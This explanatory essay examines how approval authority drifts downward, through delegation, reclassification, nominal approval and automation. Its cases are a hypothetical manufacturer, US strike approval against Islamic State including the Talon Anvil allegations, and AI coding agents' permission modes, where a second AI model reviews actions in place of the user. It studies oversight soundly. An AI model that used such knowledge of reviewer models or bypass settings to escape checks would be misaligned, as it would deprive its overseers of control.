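# Why Approval Authority for Consequential Automated Actions Drifts Downward Over Time

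## What does it mean for approval authority to move down?

Until August 2026, Claude Code, an AI programming assistant made by Anthropic, normally waited for the user's approval before it edited a file or ran a command. Now, new sessions on Anthropic's paid individual and team plans start with a second AI model checking those actions in the user's place, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

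Approval authority is the right to say yes or no to an action before anyone carries it out. Armies, companies and governments mostly assign it by rank, so that costlier or more dangerous actions need approval from more senior people. Downward drift is a fall over time in the seniority, scrutiny or human involvement behind approvals of the same kind of action. If a firm makes smaller payments this year than last, junior staff will approve more of them, but this isn't drift if a payment of any given size still needs the same approval. A single exception isn't drift either, such as a finance director letting a deputy approve payments during her two-week holiday, provided she takes the authority back.

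### Four ways down

Most sizable companies keep a table of spending limits by rank. At a hypothetical manufacturer, a supervisor can approve payments up to 5,000 dollars, a department head up to 50,000, and the finance director up to 500,000. Only the board can approve anything larger. A 200,000-dollar bill therefore needs the finance director's approval, but there are four ways it could be paid without her careful approval.

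**Formal delegation** is a written change that lets a lower rank approve what a higher rank used to approve. For example, the board raises the department heads' limit to 250,000 dollars, so one of them can now sign the bill. The change is recorded in a dated document, so anyone who objects can identify the decision to challenge.

**Reclassification** means placing an action in a category that needs less approval while the rules stay the same. The manufacturer exempts emergency repairs from its table because a flooded plant shouldn't have to wait for a signature. A department head enters the bill as an emergency repair and pays it. The pump may really have been about to fail, but the ledger entry would look the same if it wasn't.

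**Nominal approval** comes from the same person as before, but that person has too little time or attention to catch errors. The finance director signs the bill in a Friday batch of sixty that she clears in twenty minutes. That gives her twenty seconds for each, enough to notice an extra zero but little else.

**Automated approval** replaces a person with a rule or a model. For example, accounting software pays a bill after matching it to a purchase order and a delivery note, while the finance director sees a monthly total.

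Real cases combine these. Somebody has to authorise the accounting software, so automated approval often comes through a formal delegation. Anthropic's August change clearly involved both.

### How a military strike gets approved

The US military grades strikes by expected harm to civilians, using a procedure called collateral damage estimation. The Joint Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) divides the procedure into five levels. The analyst first draws a hazard area around the target and looks for civilian buildings and other protected objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. If there are some, the analyst goes up a level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon shrink the hazard area. At level 4, for example, the warhead has to explode underground or inside the target building. Analysts estimate casualties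 only at level 5, when no restriction has cleared the hazard area.

That estimate rests on three factors, which the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009) sets out for a briefing audience:

expected casualties = affected area × people per unit of area × casualty factor

The casualty factor is the fraction of people present who are likely to become casualties, and is either 1.0 or 0.25. Suppose 400 square metres of an apartment block lie inside the hazard area, five people normally occupy each 100 square metres, and the factor is 0.25. Then twenty people are at risk and the estimate is five casualties.

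Analysts then compare the estimate with the non-combatant value, the number of expected civilian casualties up to which a given commander may approve a strike. If the value is ten, the commander can decide on the apartment block. If it is zero, the same strike is classed as "5-High" and counts as a sensitive target. The decision then goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President "unless delegated otherwise" under the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may fire. This broad exception allows a formal delegation for a single operation without any change to the method of estimation. The value could also depend on the target. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who helped run the air campaign against Islamic State, told the trade publication Defense Daily that Osama bin Laden would carry a value of 30 and a low-level enemy commander typically zero.

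"Target engagement authority" means both the officer entitled to approve a particular strike and that officer's power to approve it. Huntley (2022), who advised such an officer as a Navy lawyer, describes the job in *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process* and stresses that the lawyer has no veto.

The procedure also depends on how much time is available. A deliberate strike hits a target that planners knew about beforehand, and staff may vet it for weeks or months. A dynamic strike hits a target found during an operation, so the same questions have to be answered in hours or sometimes minutes, with whatever intelligence and weapons are available. When even that is too slow, a controller on the ground or the aircrew can make a "field" estimate, usually spoken, which the Joint Staff classes as a degraded mode that creates more risk.

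Self-defence loosens approval requirements further. When US forces face an attack, or clear signs that one is imminent, the most senior person on the ground may have authority to call in a strike that would otherwise need a general's approval, often without a formal estimate. Waldman and Paradis (2022), in *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making*, treat self-defence as a separate type of strike outside the targeting manual, while Huntley treats it as a justification for a dynamic strike. Either way, it works like the manufacturer's emergency repair, a category that exists for good reasons but bypasses most levels of approval.

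### How an AI agent's settings work

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or making purchases. A permission prompt is its request for a person's yes or no before it takes one action. Vendors let users choose how often the prompts appear. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six settings for Claude Code, four of which form a ladder:

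| Setting | What runs without a prompt | Who reviews other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | The user |
| Accept edits | Reading and editing files, common file commands such as copying and moving | The user |
| Auto | Everything, subject to background checks | A second AI model, for most actions |
| Bypass permissions | Everything, with a few exceptions | The user, for those exceptions only |

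The remaining two modes are harder to place. In plan mode, the agent explores and proposes a plan, and it normally makes no edits until the user approves it. In "don't ask" mode, the agent can use only tools that somebody approved in advance.

The small exceptions in the bottom row include commands that would delete a critical folder, such as the user's entire home directory. At one stage, no setting let these commands run automatically. Anthropic has since given users of the bypass setting a way to turn off the prompt for these commands too.

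Other vendors offer similar levels of permission. Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes default, auto and bypass settings for the cloud data company's coding agent. Under the default setting, users can answer each prompt with allow once, allow for the session, always allow, or reject. Choosing "always allow" turns approval of one action into a standing rule for that tool on that machine, which lasts until somebody resets it.

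Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, choose separately when the agent must ask for approval and who answers. The agent can be set to ask before running any command outside a trusted set, only when it needs to leave its sandbox (the walled-off part of the computer it works in), or never. Either the user or a reviewer agent can answer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* is a very clean case of automated approval because only the reviewer changes, while the agent keeps the same sandbox and the same limits on files and network.

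### Measuring drift

Checking the imaginary manufacturer's table of spending limits is not enough to detect drift, because reclassification and nominal approval leave the table unchanged, and automated approval can too. The evidence is in what people did, and four measures capture most of it: the rank of the approver, the share of actions using an exempt category, the time per decision, and the refusal rate.

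The approver's rank is the most obvious measure, but it is easy to get wrong because the count has to include actions that never came up for approval. Suppose the manufacturer makes 100 payments in a year that are large enough to need the finance director's approval. Ten go out as emergency repairs without reaching her, and she approves the other 90. Two years later, 60 go out as emergency repairs and she approves 40. Her share has fallen from 90 percent to 40, but an auditor who opens her approval file will find her signature on every payment in it, in both years.

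In the same figures, the exempt share rose from 10 percent to 60 percent. In the military case, one Air Force officer said self-defence strikes made up about 80 percent of US sorties by late 2018, a figure Waldman and Paradis take from the New York Times. Huntley cautions against treating such numbers as evidence of wrongdoing. Islamic State had no marked bases and attacked from civilian locations, and American troops who travelled with partner forces were more often in danger, so many of these strikes would have happened even under a very scrupulous commander. An auditor can use a high share to decide where to look, but would still need to examine the individual cases.

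Time per decision can rule out a proper review but can't confirm one. If the finance director approved a bill in twenty seconds, she did not read the contract behind it, but she may not have read it even if she took twenty minutes.

The refusal rate is the most tempting measure and probably the most ambiguous. When Gersten expected a strike to exceed the non-combatant value, he would call General Lloyd Austin, then head of US Central Command, sometimes waking him at night. Gersten told Defense Daily that "100 times out of 100" Austin's answer was to do what he thought best. The decision formally went up to Austin, but Gersten still made the judgement. That is one officer's recollection, though, and Austin would also have refused nothing if Gersten had brought him only good requests. A refusal rate means little without some idea of how many requests deserved refusal. Comparing rates across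 types of request helps a bit. Claude Code users reject 3 percent of permission prompts but 39 percent of the plans it shows them, although a plan also gives people more to disagree with.

The written rule can also mislead in the opposite direction. In 2018 the Pentagon removed non-combatant values from its doctrine, and a spokesman later told Defense Daily that it had found them neither effective nor useful. If Gersten's experience was typical, this removed a level of approval that had provided little check, though the change would look larger to someone reading only the doctrine. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argues that the values were useful because they forced commanders to discuss civilian deaths when they might otherwise not have. She may well be right even if every request was approved, because some officers will decide not to make a request that means waking a general, and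 a refusal rate doesn't include requests that were never made.

### When moving down is right

Drift, as defined here, is not necessarily a fault. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* advises commanders to delegate the authority to engage a dynamic target to whichever command post has the best information and direct contact with the people operating the weapons. This will often not be the most senior post. The doctrine also warns that faster decisions carry more risk because they leave less time for coordination, and it allows authority over some sensitive targets to stay above even the commander of the whole joint force.

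Waldman and Paradis want automatic audits of strikes that bypass the normal process, but they accept that some strikes have to bypass it. They give the example of Deir al-Zour, Syria, in 2018, when about 500 fighters attacked 40 American special operators, who held them off overnight with self-defence air strikes and with no US casualties. It would have been a mistake to require Washington's approval for each of those strikes.

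Claude Code's new default reduced human involvement in approvals, so it counts as downward drift, even though scrutiny, another part of the definition, may have increased. In Anthropic's own testing, the second model caught far more dangerous commands than people did. "Downward" describes where the decision went, so a claim that decisions got worse needs its own evidence.

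## Why do speed and volume push decisions to lower levels?

Suppose that one finance director reviews every large payment at the imaginary manufacturer. A review takes her five minutes on average, so she can handle 12 requests an hour. If requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time between a request and its answer:

mean time in system = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

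At 6 requests an hour, an answer takes 1/(12 − 6) of an hour, or 10 minutes, with five minutes waiting and five under review. At 11 an hour, it takes 60 minutes, although the reviewer still spends only five minutes on the request. At 12 or more, the backlog can grow without limit.

| Requests per hour | Share of her time spent reviewing | Mean time to an answer | Average number of requests in her queue |
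|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 1 |
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes | 3 |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 11 |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours | 23 |
| 12 or more | 100% | No stable average | Keeps growing |

Delays get long well before a reviewer runs out of hours because requests come in bunches, and she can't use quiet periods to review requests that haven't arrived. If she is busy half the time, she clears each bunch in the next lull, but when she is busy 92 percent of the time, she has hardly any lulls to catch up in.

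This also means that long delays appear suddenly. If requests start at 6 an hour and grow by 10 percent a year, an answer takes an average of 15 minutes after three years, 44 minutes after six, and more than three hours after seven. During the eighth year, requests begin to arrive faster than reviewers can answer them, and the backlog keeps growing. AI agents can cause the same growth within days, because they generate requests without adding reviewers.

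Short deadlines cause problems even when volume is modest. If an answer is useless after ten minutes and the approver takes requests in order, 37 percent of her answers come too late at 6 requests an hour, and 85 percent come too late at 11 an hour.

At 11 an hour, the company has six ways out:

- Delegate. If department heads take 5 of the 11 requests, her average falls back to 10 minutes.
- Review faster. If she spends four minutes on each request instead of five, the average falls from 60 minutes to 15.
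- Reclassify. If 2 of the 11 go out as emergency repairs, it falls to 20 minutes.
- Automate. Software that pays routine bills shortens the queue in the same way as delegation, without using up the department heads' time.
- Add reviewers. A second person of the same rank, sharing the same queue, brings the average down to just over 6 minutes.
- Limit requests. A cap of 6 an hour restores the 10-minute average, but the other 5 payments have to wait or never happen.

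Adding reviewers and limiting requests keep the decision at the level the company chose, while the other four options move it downward. All six can reduce the delay, but some are much easier to start than others. Hiring a second finance director means paying another salary, and there may be no suitable candidate. Capping requests means telling department heads that their work will wait. Reviewing each request a minute faster requires nobody's consent and cuts the delay by three quarters that same afternoon.

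### When delegating pays

A company also has to decide which requests to hand down. A simple rule is to delegate when

cost of delay saved > added chance of a wrong approval × loss from a wrong approval

Suppose a quick answer from a department head saves 500 dollars per request, and one request in 100 should be refused. If the finance director wrongly approves 10 percent of those bad requests and a department head wrongly approves 20 percent, delegating raises the chance that any given request is wrongly approved by 0.1 percentage points, from 0.1 percent to 0.2 percent.

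If a wrong approval costs 100,000 dollars, delegating adds an expected loss of 100 dollars per request. This is less than the 500 dollars it saves, so the company should delegate. If a wrong approval costs 5 million dollars, the added expected loss is 5,000 dollars, and the finance director should keep the decision. Delegating breaks even when a wrong approval costs 500,000 dollars.

Volume alone can make delegation worthwhile. Suppose the 500 dollars is the cost of an hour's delay, and department heads answer at once. When the finance director receives 6 requests an hour, delegating one of the smaller requests saves ten minutes, worth 83 dollars, which doesn't cover the added expected loss of 100 dollars. When she receives 11 an hour, delegating one saves a full hour, worth 500 dollars, which more than covers the loss, even though the payments are just as risky as before.

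The rule works well if somebody applies it to each request, but companies usually write rules for whole classes of requests, and a class can contain very different risks. If a class has 99 requests where a mistake costs $100,000 and one where it costs $5 million, the average mistake costs $149,000. Delegating then adds an expected loss of $149 per request, far below $500, so the company delegates the whole class, including the one request it should have kept.

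This is a reasonable decision if the only alternative is to send everything to the finance director. Delegating all 100 requests saves 50,000 dollars in delay and adds 14,900 in expected losses, for a net gain of 35,100. Sending only the large request to the director would raise the gain to 39,600, but someone would have to sort the requests to find it. If sorting costs more than 45 dollars a request, delegating everything is better for the company.

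The least reliable number in this calculation is the error rate for the large request. A department head who has never seen a 5-million-dollar mistake may be much worse at spotting one. If delegating adds a percentage point to the chance of a wrong approval in that case, the added expected loss for the class rises to 59,900 dollars, and delegating no longer pays. The company has plenty of experience with the 99 small requests and very little with the large one, so it will probably assume the same error rate applies to both.

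### Keeping the signature and losing the decision

The delegation rule assumes that if the finance director keeps a decision, she actually makes it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models what happens when she doesn't. It distinguishes formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision).

In their model, a boss and a subordinate both investigate a set of possible projects. The boss works out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. Each can raise that probability by working harder. If the boss knows the answer, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate knows, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, since she has nothing better to go on. Her expected payoff is

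E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − cost of her effort

where B is the profit from her preferred project and α is the fraction of B that she can expect from his.

Suppose the subordinate always studies the proposals, so that e is 1. If the boss understands 80 percent of them, the subordinate's recommendation settles the other 20 percent. If she gets busier and understands only 30 percent, his recommendation settles 70 percent. She signs off on every project in both cases, and the rules have not changed.

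Aghion and Tirole then give the boss more subordinates. Reviewing projects becomes harder as she spreads her effort across all of them, so she learns less about each one's projects and approves more bad ones. But the subordinates also work harder, because she is less likely to overrule them. In the model this second effect is strong enough that the best-run firm always overloads its boss somewhat. Overloading her encourages the staff because they believe she is too busy to interfere, whereas they wouldn't believe a promise to leave them alone.

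Urgency has a similar effect. When the boss investigates only after a proposal arrives, each day she spends checking loses a day of profit. The shorter the product's life, the sooner she stops checking, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves without checking at all. This gives a subordinate with a project she would dislike a reason to submit it late, although a late proposal may make her suspicious.

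The paper is theoretical and doesn't test its model, and one assumption matters a great deal for dangerous actions. The basic model assumes that a boss who knows nothing about a recommended project still expects to benefit from it, so she should approve it. That is reasonable for a new product line but much less so for an air strike. Aghion and Tirole relax the assumption in a footnote. If one project would lose money and the subordinate can prove that his is a different one, the boss should withhold approval until he does. So a boss who hasn't had time to understand a request can refuse it, provided the organisation will tolerate the delay.

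Their model also predicts that bosses will mostly give away formal authority over matters that are unimportant to them, or where they trust the subordinate. Together with overload, this suggests that drift in the most serious decisions will take the form of nominal approval, where the boss keeps the right to decide but no longer has the time to use it.

Delegating decisions may not end the problem, either. *On the Design of Hierarchies* (1999) starts from the premise that owners lack the time to exercise their authority, so they delegate it to subordinates. Those subordinates also have limited time, so they delegate in turn. At the manufacturer, a department head who takes over the finance director's overflow has her own queue.

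### Passing only the exceptions upward

Organizations have a well-known way to get most of the benefit of delegation while keeping control of the large cases. In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano published a model of a firm in which matching each problem with someone who can solve it is expensive. The cheapest arrangement is for production workers to learn the common, easy problems and pass the rest to specialists. The specialists see only the exceptions, so a few of them can support many workers.

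Under this model, department heads would approve the 99 ordinary requests in the mixed class of payments and send the large one up. With 11 requests arriving an hour, about one would reach the finance director every nine hours, and her queue would practically disappear. In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey of the work that grew out of the model, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report that the young empirical literature had so far confirmed many of the model's main implications.

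For approvals, the difficulty is recognising the exception. A worker in Garicano's model knows when a problem is beyond him, but a department head can approve a disastrous payment because it looks like the other 99, and the finance director never hears about it. Passing up exceptions works best when the warning sign is easy to see, such as the size of a bill, and much less well when the danger is in the details, such as an unlimited penalty clause in a small contract.

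The model also allows decisions to move upward. Easier communication makes it worthwhile to send more questions to higher levels, so a faster organisation doesn't necessarily delegate more.

### Why reviewers miss rare bad requests

Even a reviewer with enough time may miss bad requests when they are rare, because people searching for something are more likely to miss it if it seldom appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

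Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated the effect in 2005, in an experiment modelled on airport baggage screening. Volunteers looked for a tool in cluttered images of overlapping objects. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, they missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Some misses in experiments like this happen because people press "no" too quickly after seeing hundreds of images without a target. People can catch some of these mistakes if they are allowed to correct their last answer.

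Haste of that kind is a less likely explanation for the errors in a study at a Boston hospital. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 specialist radiologists. They spread the additions over nine months, so that cancers still made up only about 1 percent of cases. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing that it was a study, and missed 12 percent of the cancers. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the laboratory, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

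The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. For instance, radiologists in the laboratory knew that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful and so worked against the result. A cleaner comparison wasn't possible because a clinic where half the patients had cancer would have been obviously fake.

People seem to change how much evidence they want before they raise an alarm, and how soon they stop looking. In the clinic the radiologists also raised somewhat fewer false alarms, on 20 percent of healthy cases against 27 percent in the laboratory, though that difference could be chance. This adjustment is usually sensible when the thing they are looking for is rare, but it is a poor one when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

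The effect may get worse as targets get rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal items. Players spotted 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

The low-prevalence effect is also hard to reduce through training or management. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce it, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to answer more slowly. The only one that worked was a burst of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect "particularly stubborn" and notes that it also appears in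 airport screeners and in drivers watching for hazards.

Unlike someone reading an X-ray, a finance director reviewing a payment request can ask questions or phone the supplier, so the 30 percent figure shouldn't be applied to her. But if she reviews many requests and rarely finds anything wrong, her attention will probably suffer in a similar way. If so, a filter that removes most of the bad requests before they reach her would make her worse at catching the rest.

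This affects the decision to delegate. In the worked example, delegating was risky because the finance director missed 10 percent of bad requests and department heads missed 20 percent. If boredom and a long queue raise her miss rate to 20 percent, her review no longer adds any protection, and under the delegation rule the company should hand down even the 5-million-dollar decisions. A period of nominal approval can therefore make a later formal delegation appear to add no risk.

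### When a machine has already checked

Reviewers increasingly see a request alongside a software assessment of it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on such an assessment instead of checking for oneself. It can lead a reviewer to miss a problem because the software raised no warning, or to follow the software's advice when other evidence shows that the advice is wrong.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran a simulated flight task in which some participants had a very reliable but not perfect computer aid and others had only the instruments. Those with the aid missed more events when it failed to alert them. They also followed its wrong advice, even though their instruments were correct and in plain view.

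At the manufacturer, the accounting software might mark a bill "matched" because the invoice agrees with the purchase order. The match doesn't show whether the order itself was fraudulent, but a finance director with eleven requests in her queue may well take it as a reason to sign. As the software becomes more reliable, signing on that basis becomes more reasonable on any given day, but errors also become rarer, and her task then has the same features that made the radiologists miss cancers.

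A machine's assessment can still improve the final decision if the machine catches more than the reviewer stops catching. The radiologists in the hospital study used overlays from detection software in both the clinic and the laboratory. The overlays evidently didn't remove the low-prevalence effect, but the study had no comparison without them, so it can't show whether they helped or made the radiologists complacent.

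### Delays are visible and prevented disasters are not

All of these calculations need an estimate of what careful review prevents, but an organisation knows much more about what review costs. At 11 requests an hour, over eight-hour days and 250 working days, the finance director receives 22,000 requests a year. At 500 dollars per request, the delay costs 11 million dollars a year. Department heads experience the delay every day and can state its cost at any budget meeting.

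The benefit is much harder to observe. In the mixed class, 220 of those requests are large, and about two of them deserve refusal. If the finance director misses 10 percent of bad requests, a 5-million-dollar mistake gets past her about once every four and a half years. If department heads miss 20 percent, one gets past them about once every two years and three months. The risk has doubled, but the chance of no large loss in the first three years after delegation is still better than one in four. Managers could easily take those three years as proof that the senior review was unnecessary. Several theories of how organisations drift start from this kind of false reassurance.

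When the finance director does stop a bad payment, the 5 million dollars never shows up as a loss. Her file shows a refused request, and perhaps a complaint from the department head who made it. Somebody could investigate what would have happened, but an overloaded office doesn't have the time, and the answer will often be debatable.

A large loss after delegation doesn't prove that delegation caused it either, because the finance director might have missed the problem too. Evans and colleagues could count their radiologists' mistakes because they had planted cases with known answers. Without planted requests, the company would need decades of data on large losses to distinguish a reviewer who misses 10 percent of bad requests from one who misses 20 percent.

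## What happened to strike approval in the war against Islamic State?

The United States began bombing Islamic State in August 2014, after the group had seized large parts of Iraq and Syria. At first, a strike that put civilians at risk needed approval from General Lloyd Austin at US Central Command in Tampa, Florida. Less than two and a half years later, colonels in Iraq were approving strikes, and some troops in the field could call them in without asking a command centre. (US generals have between one and four stars, and a colonel ranks just below them.)

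| From | Who could approve a strike |
|---|---|
| August 2014 | The four-star general in Tampa, then a three-star general in Kuwait for strikes with no expected civilian deaths |
| Autumn 2014 | One-star generals in Iraq if they expected no civilian deaths, otherwise Tampa |
| September 2015 | A three-star general and his one-star subordinates, including some strikes expected to harm civilians |
| Autumn 2016 | Colonels in Baghdad and Erbil |
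| December 2016 | Some troops in the field could call in strikes directly |

### From Tampa to Baghdad

In the first year, Central Command set the non-combatant value at zero, so a strike that might kill even one civilian had to go to its headquarters in Tampa for approval. Pilots complained that approval for a dynamic target routinely took more than half an hour, and sometimes hours. Over the first ten months, only about a quarter of attack flights dropped a weapon. A retired officer told Military Times that planners had found seven Islamic State headquarters buildings in Raqqa soon after the bombing of Syria began, but didn't bomb them because civilians were too close.

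Slow approval was only part of the problem. Surveillance drones were scarce, and a deliberate target took three to six weeks to prepare. Clear targets could also speed up approval without lowering the approver's rank. In the Syrian town of Kobani, where a front line separated Islamic State from the Kurdish defenders, approval took minutes on average, according to Lieutenant General John Hesterman, who ran the air war.

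Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland took command of the campaign in September 2015, and Central Command gave him authority to approve more of the riskier strikes. He passed that authority on to the one-star generals in charge of the strike cells in Baghdad and Erbil, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gradualism to a Fault* (2021). A strike cell is an operations room where staff watch drone video, check intelligence and direct aircraft. Six defence officials told Military Times in the spring of 2016 that commanders in several areas could now approve strikes expected to cause up to 10 civilian casualties. An area might be as small as a city block, and the permission might last only a few hours. The riskiest strikes still needed White House approval.

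The official reason for delegating approval was speed. "We don't have to send requests all the way to Tampa anymore," Colonel Steve Warren, a military spokesman in Baghdad, told reporters, according to Military Times. He said the change would not increase civilian casualties. Another spokesman said that delegation made the force "faster and more agile" without changing its standards, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*.

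Warren also said that headquarters delegated approval for a type of target once it had seen that type often enough, telling the task force, "You don't need to show us that anymore." His example was oil trucks. As with the manufacturer's mixed payments, the cases could differ in ways that mattered. Most trucks on a desert road may look alike to a planner in Tampa, but one of them may be parked beside a house, and the drivers were often civilians. US aircraft sometimes dropped leaflets before bombing to tell the drivers to run.

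An allowance of 10 casualties was a large increase from zero, but zero was unusually strict. During the 2007 surge of US troops in Iraq, the non-combatant value for some targets was as high as 26, the retired officer said. In Afghanistan in 2010 it was nine. The highest reported value therefore fell from 26 to nine to zero before it rose to 10. The limit loosened steadily only if the comparison starts in 2014. The officer said the value depended on how important the target was and how sensitive the local population was to foreign troops, so these numbers don't measure caution alone.

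In *Gradualism to a Fault*, Benjamin Lambeth argues that the early strictness was a mistake that prolonged the war by at least two years. If he is right, the delay also led to more deaths, because Islamic State went on killing people in the territory it held. But his estimate assumes that faster approval would have made the campaign much more effective. In the first year, planners had few well-prepared targets, and the Iraqi army was not yet ready to retake the cities.

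### Calling in strikes without a strike cell

In the autumn of 2016, MacFarland's successor, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, extended strike approval to the colonels in the Baghdad and Erbil strike cells, who ranked below the existing approvers. That finally provided enough approvers to cover every hour of the day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The next change came in December 2016, during the battle for Mosul. American advisers with Iraqi units had previously needed approval from a command centre in Baghdad before a strike. A directive that month gave some of them the "ability to call in airstrikes without going through a strike cell", a military spokesman confirmed to the Associated Press. An Iraqi general under mortar fire could then phone an American lieutenant colonel directly to ask for support, according to Business Insider's *The Pentagon says its rules of engagement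 haven't changed*.

The Pentagon told reporters that the military had not loosened its rules. A spokesman for the lieutenant colonel said that the procedures had changed but the rules of engagement had not. Business Insider wrote that this may be technically accurate, since those rules govern when troops may fire, whereas the directive changed who had to approve first. Someone comparing only the 2015 and 2017 rules of engagement could have missed the most important change. Townsend did acknowledge some "minor adjustments" to the written rules as well, but said they were classified.

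A strike cell added several checks before a weapon hit its target. In March 2017 Brigadier General Rick Uribe, who approved strikes in parts of Iraq, showed the Los Angeles Times around the cell in Baghdad. Before approving a target that nobody on the ground could see, his staff needed two kinds of intelligence from different sources. They also scanned the area for civilians, and Iraqi officials could veto the strike. The controller guiding the weapon could still call off the strike if somebody walked into view. Uribe played a video of a militant in Mosul dragging a child, and said the cell had decided not to strike.

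His visitors had come because of an explosion on March 17 that flattened a city block in west Mosul and killed 200 people or more. A senior US officer acknowledged that an American strike was probably responsible. Survivors suggested that militants had herded families into houses and put snipers on the roofs to attract a strike. Human Rights Watch argued that the December directive could explain the rising number of deaths, because fewer Americans were now looking at each target. Townsend denied that the adjustments to the rules had contributed to the March 17 strike.

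Bypassing the cell may not always make a strike more dangerous. An adviser on the next street may know more about a building than a general watching it from Baghdad, and Uribe's procedure accepted direct observation in place of the two intelligence sources. But the adviser may be under fire, and he can't see the back of the building. When the cell was involved, someone who was not in danger also looked at the target.

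Some controllers also got around cautious approvers from allied countries. Each country in the coalition kept an officer in the air operations centre who could refuse to let its aircraft hit a target, and many of these officers were stricter than the Americans. By asking for a particular bomb that only US aircraft carried, these controllers effectively chose who would approve the strike, though they still needed approval.

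### Talon Anvil

In December 2021 the New York Times reported on a secret strike cell called Talon Anvil, which had hunted Islamic State targets from 2014 to 2019. At times it had fewer than 20 members, according to the summary in Stars and Stripes (2021). They came mainly from Delta Force, an elite Army unit, and worked in three shifts around the clock. Dave Philipps, one of the reporters, estimated that the cell launched 80 or 90 percent of the strikes in the air war, although he had no exact figure.

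According to Quay's summary of the investigation in *NYT*, the approver was often the most senior enlisted soldier on duty, in many cases a sergeant first class, who ranks far below a colonel. Delta Force was also outside MacFarland's chain of command, though he could veto its operations. The official sequence from four-star generals to colonels may therefore describe only some of the strikes.

In a Fresh Air interview, *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria*, Philipps explained why the cell used the self-defence category. The commander who normally approved its strikes said no or told it to wait more often than the cell liked. The cell therefore began to describe most of its strikes as self-defence, including some on targets well behind the front line. This would make sense if the sergeants could approve self-defence strikes themselves but needed an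 officer for the rest. If the account is accurate, it is a very clear case of reclassification.

Before dawn one day in March 2017, the cell told its drone crews that it wanted to use up every bomb and missile they carried. In the farming village of Karama, it chose a building that its intelligence identified as a command centre. The crews saw no movement, picked up no enemy radios or phones, and wanted to wait a few hours, but the cell ordered a 500-pound bomb dropped. Women and children stumbled out of the smoke, and the crews counted more than two dozen people dead or seriously injured. They reported it, but Central Command later told the Times that no such strike had happened. Fresh Air's interview doesn't establish whether the cell had classed the strike as self-defence.

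Experience seems to have mattered as well, with new approvers making more errors and learning from mistakes that killed people. Members served for about three months before being replaced. People who worked with the cell told Philipps that they could sometimes tell when a new member had arrived because bad strikes came in clusters.

Some pilots refused to drop their bombs, intelligence analysts argued over the phone about whether figures on the screen were fighters or children, and CIA officials complained to the cell's superiors. A pilot could keep his own aircraft from striking, but the analysts and the CIA could only protest, and the Times's sources said that commanders ignored their reports.

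These allegations come largely from four anonymous officials who dealt directly with the cell on hundreds of strikes. Stars and Stripes reported that several current and former senior special operations officers denied a widespread pattern of carelessness. Townsend attributed the civilian deaths to "the misfortunes of war" and pointed out that he had ordered casualty reports to be published monthly.

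### Wes Bryant's rebuttal

The most detailed reply came from Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force master sergeant who had directed strikes under the command of generals. The Lieber Institute, a West Point centre for the law of war, published it in June 2022 as *U.S. Strike Cells*.

Bryant rejects the claim that sergeants approved strikes, writing that enlisted personnel "are not, and never have been" the final approval authority. Every strike cell worked under a senior commander, and a designated senior officer either gave final approval for each strike or delegated that power to a subordinate commander. He also thinks the Times underrated the sergeants. A special operations sergeant may have years of expensive training and long combat experience, and officers of all ranks defer to such people on difficult decisions.

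The last point makes the two accounts easier to reconcile than Bryant may have intended. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an officer who defers to an expert keeps formal authority while the expert has real authority. This may be a good arrangement, since a controller with ten years of experience may well judge a strike better than a colonel who has just arrived. But it would also explain why people who watched the cell at work thought a sergeant was making the decisions. Whether an officer examined each strike before the sergeant acted remains in dispute, and the records that could settle this are secret.

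Bryant argues that the Times misunderstood the rules on self-defence. They cover designated partner forces as well as Americans, so they could include the Syrian fighters whom Americans were advising. They also set no maximum distance. A column of gun trucks driving towards a partner unit is a threat while it is still miles away, as is an artillery piece with the unit in range. An ordinary car on a road might qualify, but only if intercepted calls and surveillance showed that the people inside were planning an attack. In such cases, deliberate approval could come too late.

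This is a good answer to one part of the case against Talon Anvil, because a strike far from the fighting could be lawful self-defence. But the Times's sources also alleged that the cell chose the self-defence label to escape a commander who kept refusing. Broad rules don't refute that allegation, and they make it harder to check, because a soldier who wants to avoid review can give the same justification as one who sincerely fears an attack, and fewer people examine the target in either case.

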